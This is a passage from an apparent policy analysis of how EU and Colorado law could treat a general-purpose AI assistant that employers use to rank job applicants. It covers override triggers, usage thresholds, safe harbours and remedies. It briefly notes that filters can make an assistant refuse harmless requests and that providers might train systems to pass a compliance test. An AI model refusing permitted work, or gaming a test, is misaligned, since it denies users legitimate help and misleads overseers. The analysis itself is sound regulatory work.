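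Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decision-making technology "that is used to materially influence a consequential decision", such as whom to hire. Nobody has to assign the product a risk class in advance. An employer that rejects an applicant with the help of a ranking must have given notice that it uses such technology, and must explain the decision and the technology's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

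The statute excludes some tools that converse with consumers, if an acceptable use policy forbids using their output in consequential decisions and the tool is not marketed, configured or intended "by a person" for such decisions. The assistant's provider might rely on this exclusion, but an employer is also a person, so the exclusion very probably fails if the employer configures the assistant to screen applicants. On a literal reading, it also fails when the manager pastes in forty CVs.

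Colorado calls the provider the "developer" and requires it to supply documentation only for uses it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for. Learning of a use can trigger the developer's duties only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. This is close to the opposite of an override, because the 4,000 employers have duties based on what they do, while the provider has none for the use it forbade.

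Enforcement of Colorado's statute is mild. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that applicants cannot sue under it, and that until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it is intentional or repeated. The attorney general's interim draft rules of October would presume material influence in some cases. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption should be narrowed to match the statute.

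### What triggers the power, and who proves it

An EU override would need a more precise trigger than "discrepancies". Drafters could tie it to what the provider says, knows or failed to prevent, or to how many people put the system to a listed use. In each case, they should define the use narrowly. For example, "recruitment" would include drafting a job advertisement, but "ranking or selecting applicants for an actual vacancy" would exclude both that task and a student's exercise.

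Any numerical threshold must specify what it counts. If it counts only employers, a single agency that ranks 400,000 applicants a month stays below it. A better rule might apply at 1,000 employers or 50,000 applicants a month, whichever comes first. It should also have a lower exit point, for example fewer than 500 employers for a full year. Otherwise, a provider near the threshold could move in and out of the class every few months.

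The authority should have to prove the use, because a provider cannot easily prove that something is not happening. If the threshold were 3,000 employers, the earlier survey of 1,000 business customers would not be enough, because its result was compatible with as few as 2,600. If the authority questioned 3,000 customers and again found 2%, the range would narrow to about 3,100 to 5,100 employers, which would be sufficient proof because the whole range is above the threshold.

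The provider should have to prove what it has done about the use, since it holds those records. If it deletes them after the authority has opened a case, the authority should be allowed to assume that they would not have helped the provider.

### Hearing, timing and scope

Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office sends a provider its preliminary findings and may hold a "structured dialogue" with it before requesting any measure. An override could follow the same steps, but the first notice should name the use, summarise the evidence and set out how the provider could avoid reclassification. Business customers should also be able to comment, because a decision about the whole assistant would affect 196,000 customers that never use it to rank anyone.

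Reclassification should apply only from the date of the decision. Otherwise, every past sale would become illegal because the provider had not carried out a conformity assessment it had no reason to do. But during a one-year compliance period, employers would still use the system to rank 4.8 million applicants, at 400,000 a month. The authority could reduce that number by giving the provider the full year to comply but requiring it to warn employers or restrict ranking within 30 days.

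The grace period should be written into the law. In Colorado, the attorney general's office responded to requests for more time by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw makes the fair objection that this promise does not bind the office and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around.

EU legislators would also have to decide whether the exemption for systems sold before 2 December 2027 protects them from an override.

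The hardest choice is how much of the product to reclassify. The AI Act attaches its duties to a system, so drafters who want to reclassify one use have to define what counts as the system. They could treat employers' use of the assistant to rank applicants as a separate system with its own instructions, tests and conformity assessment. EU medical device law already does something similar for software that combines medical and non-medical modules. A chatbot is harder to divide into modules, so the provider would have to direct employers to a tested recruitment mode and restrict applicant ranking outside it.

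Reclassifying by customer group would be simpler if one agency did all the ranking under a named contract. It would work badly with 4,000 employers, because the authority would first have to identify them all, and the reclassification would not cover employers that signed up later.

### Four designs for the running example

Under the first design, classification depends only on how the provider presents the system. A system is high-risk if the provider offers it for a listed use in its statements, examples or sales practices, much as in the Commission's draft guidelines.

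An override power could require the authority to show that the provider knew, or should have known, of substantial high-risk use and did not take reasonable steps against it. A formal notice from the authority would establish that knowledge from then on, and the provider might have 90 days to respond.

A numerical threshold would make the system high-risk for ranking once 1,000 employers used it that way, whatever the provider had said or done.

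The last design adapts Article 5(1a), the ban on intimate images, into a test of foreseeable use and inadequate safeguards. An inspector could apply it without finding an employer that uses the assistant for hiring, by opening a business account, uploading invented CVs and asking for a shortlist 50 times. If the assistant produced one 47 times, the outcome would be foreseeable and reproducible, and a sentence in the terms forbidding this use would hardly be an adequate safeguard.

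The table assumes that the provider runs the assistant on its own servers and consistently excludes recruitment as a use. The provider also has usage reports that show the ranking, but so far it has relied on its terms alone.

| Design | Outcome for the assistant | Provider's likely response | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation only | Not high-risk | Keep its marketing consistent with the exclusion | Gives applicants no protection when employers ignore a sincere exclusion |
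| Knowledge plus inaction | High-risk for ranking if the provider does too little within 90 days of a notice | Warn or block the employers it can identify | Misses use that the provider cannot see, and may reward token efforts |
| At least 1,000 employers | High-risk for ranking | Block ranking crudely, keep fewer records or split the product | Catches providers that resist the use, and misses a single large agency |
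| Foreseeable use plus inadequate safeguards | High-risk for ranking | Add refusals and filters | Catches systems that nobody uses this way, and encourages providers to block harmless requests |

The threshold is the easiest design to state but the hardest to defend, because a provider that closed 3,000 accounts in a year could still exceed it. A provider with 900 such customers could accept them all if it did so quietly enough to avoid meeting the presentation test.

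Article 5(1a) needs several changes to fit recruitment. It requires providers to "reliably prevent" the images it covers, but ranking applicants is lawful, so an override should require only a reasonable reduction in that use. A provider should also be able to comply with the high-risk rules for ranking instead of preventing it. The power should apply only to a use that an authority has found on a substantial scale. Without that limit, every capable assistant would need safeguards against every listed use it could perform.

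With that last change, the design comes close to knowledge plus inaction, and the two work better combined. Observed use would give the authority a reason to act, a notice would remove any doubt that the provider knew, and a test of the safeguards would show whether the provider's response was more than a token. If the response failed, the authority could reclassify the assistant only for ranking. However, this version is slower than a threshold, and an authority with a few dozen staff could run only a few such cases at a time.

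### A safe harbour for effective restrictions

A provider should be able to find out in advance what it must do to avoid reclassification. Colorado's exclusion for conversational tools is a safe harbour that depends mostly on documents. The provider needs a policy and suitable marketing but does not have to stop anyone from breaking the policy. The exception in Article 25(2) of the AI Act is similar. Neither would help the applicants in the running example much.

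A stronger safe harbour could require the provider to:

- exclude the use clearly and promote nothing that contradicts the exclusion;
- test its restrictions regularly and keep the results;
- respond within a set time to reports and to accounts that repeatedly rank applicants.

The law should not require ranking to stop completely, since determined employers will relabel their CVs. But a standard based only on effort would protect a provider that installs a filter it knows to be useless. One compromise is to measure results but allow some failures. The assistant might have to decline nine in ten ranking requests from a test set that the AI Office keeps secret and changes regularly, so that providers cannot train their systems to pass it. The set should also include innocent requests, such as a student comparing textbook CVs, with a limit on how many the assistant may refuse.

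Account-level restrictions do less harm to other users than blocking single conversations. With the classifier described earlier, the provider could write only to customers with at least ten flags a month. Some careers services would also get a letter, but they could reply that they advise applicants.

A provider of downloadable systems cannot contact the people who use them. Its safe harbour should therefore depend on what it did before release, such as training the system to decline certain requests, and it should not lose protection because someone later removed that training.

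South Korea's confirmation procedure would be a useful addition. A provider could describe its restrictions on use and receive a decision within 30 or 60 days. The decision should bind the authority only while the facts stay roughly as described. Otherwise, a confirmation given when 40 employers used the system to rank applicants would still protect the provider when 4,000 did.

### Remedies short of reclassification

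The least burdensome remedy is a warning at the moment of use. When the classifier flags a conversation, the assistant could ask whether the user is choosing among real applicants. Users flagged by mistake would answer no and carry on, which would inconvenience them much less than a refusal. Employers who answered yes would get a reminder that the terms forbid ranking and that they may be taking on a provider's duties. Some employers would lie, but they would then find it hard to claim ignorance.

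An authority could also order the provider to block the use without reclassifying the system. That protects applicants sooner than a conformity assessment would, but it also means more legitimate requests are refused. Such an order makes most sense where tests show serious bias in the rankings.

A reporting duty would deal with the lack of evidence. Each year, large providers that host their own assistants could publish an estimate of how many customers use those assistants for each listed purpose, with its method and margin of error. The duty should apply whatever the system's class.

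Legislators could also require bias testing for a single use without imposing the other high-risk duties. The 2026 amendments have already removed an obstacle to such testing by adding Article 4a, under which providers and deployers of systems outside the high-risk class may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article expressly creates no duty to do so.

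None of these remedies requires an employer to tell a rejected applicant that it used AI. Colorado's approach does, and the EU could borrow it by giving anyone who uses any AI system for an Annex III purpose the deployer's duties to inform people and provide human oversight. The manager with forty CVs would then have to notify the applicants, and the assistant would keep its classification. This remedy suits the case better than an override, although the authorities would still have to check thousands of employers.

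### What needs new legislation

The Commission could base most of the presentation-only design on its guidelines, because the legal definition of intended purpose already includes promotional materials and statements. It could add examples of mixed marketing and of consistent exclusions, and explain that a salesperson's invitation to rank applicants counts as a statement.

The other three designs need an amendment to the Act. Article 6 does not classify a system as high-risk on the ground that its provider knew of a use, that 1,000 employers adopted it or that a filter was weak, and guidelines cannot add these grounds. The Commission cannot introduce them through Annex III either, because it can add only uses that providers intend. A reporting duty, an order to block a lawful use and broader duties for deployers would also need legislation.

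Some of the milder measures could begin now. Providers can voluntarily add warnings and publish usage estimates. National authorities may already advise companies on the Act, particularly small ones, although this advice is not a binding confirmation. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new systems before sale. The assistant's provider could test a recruitment mode there before deciding whether to sell it as a high-risk system.
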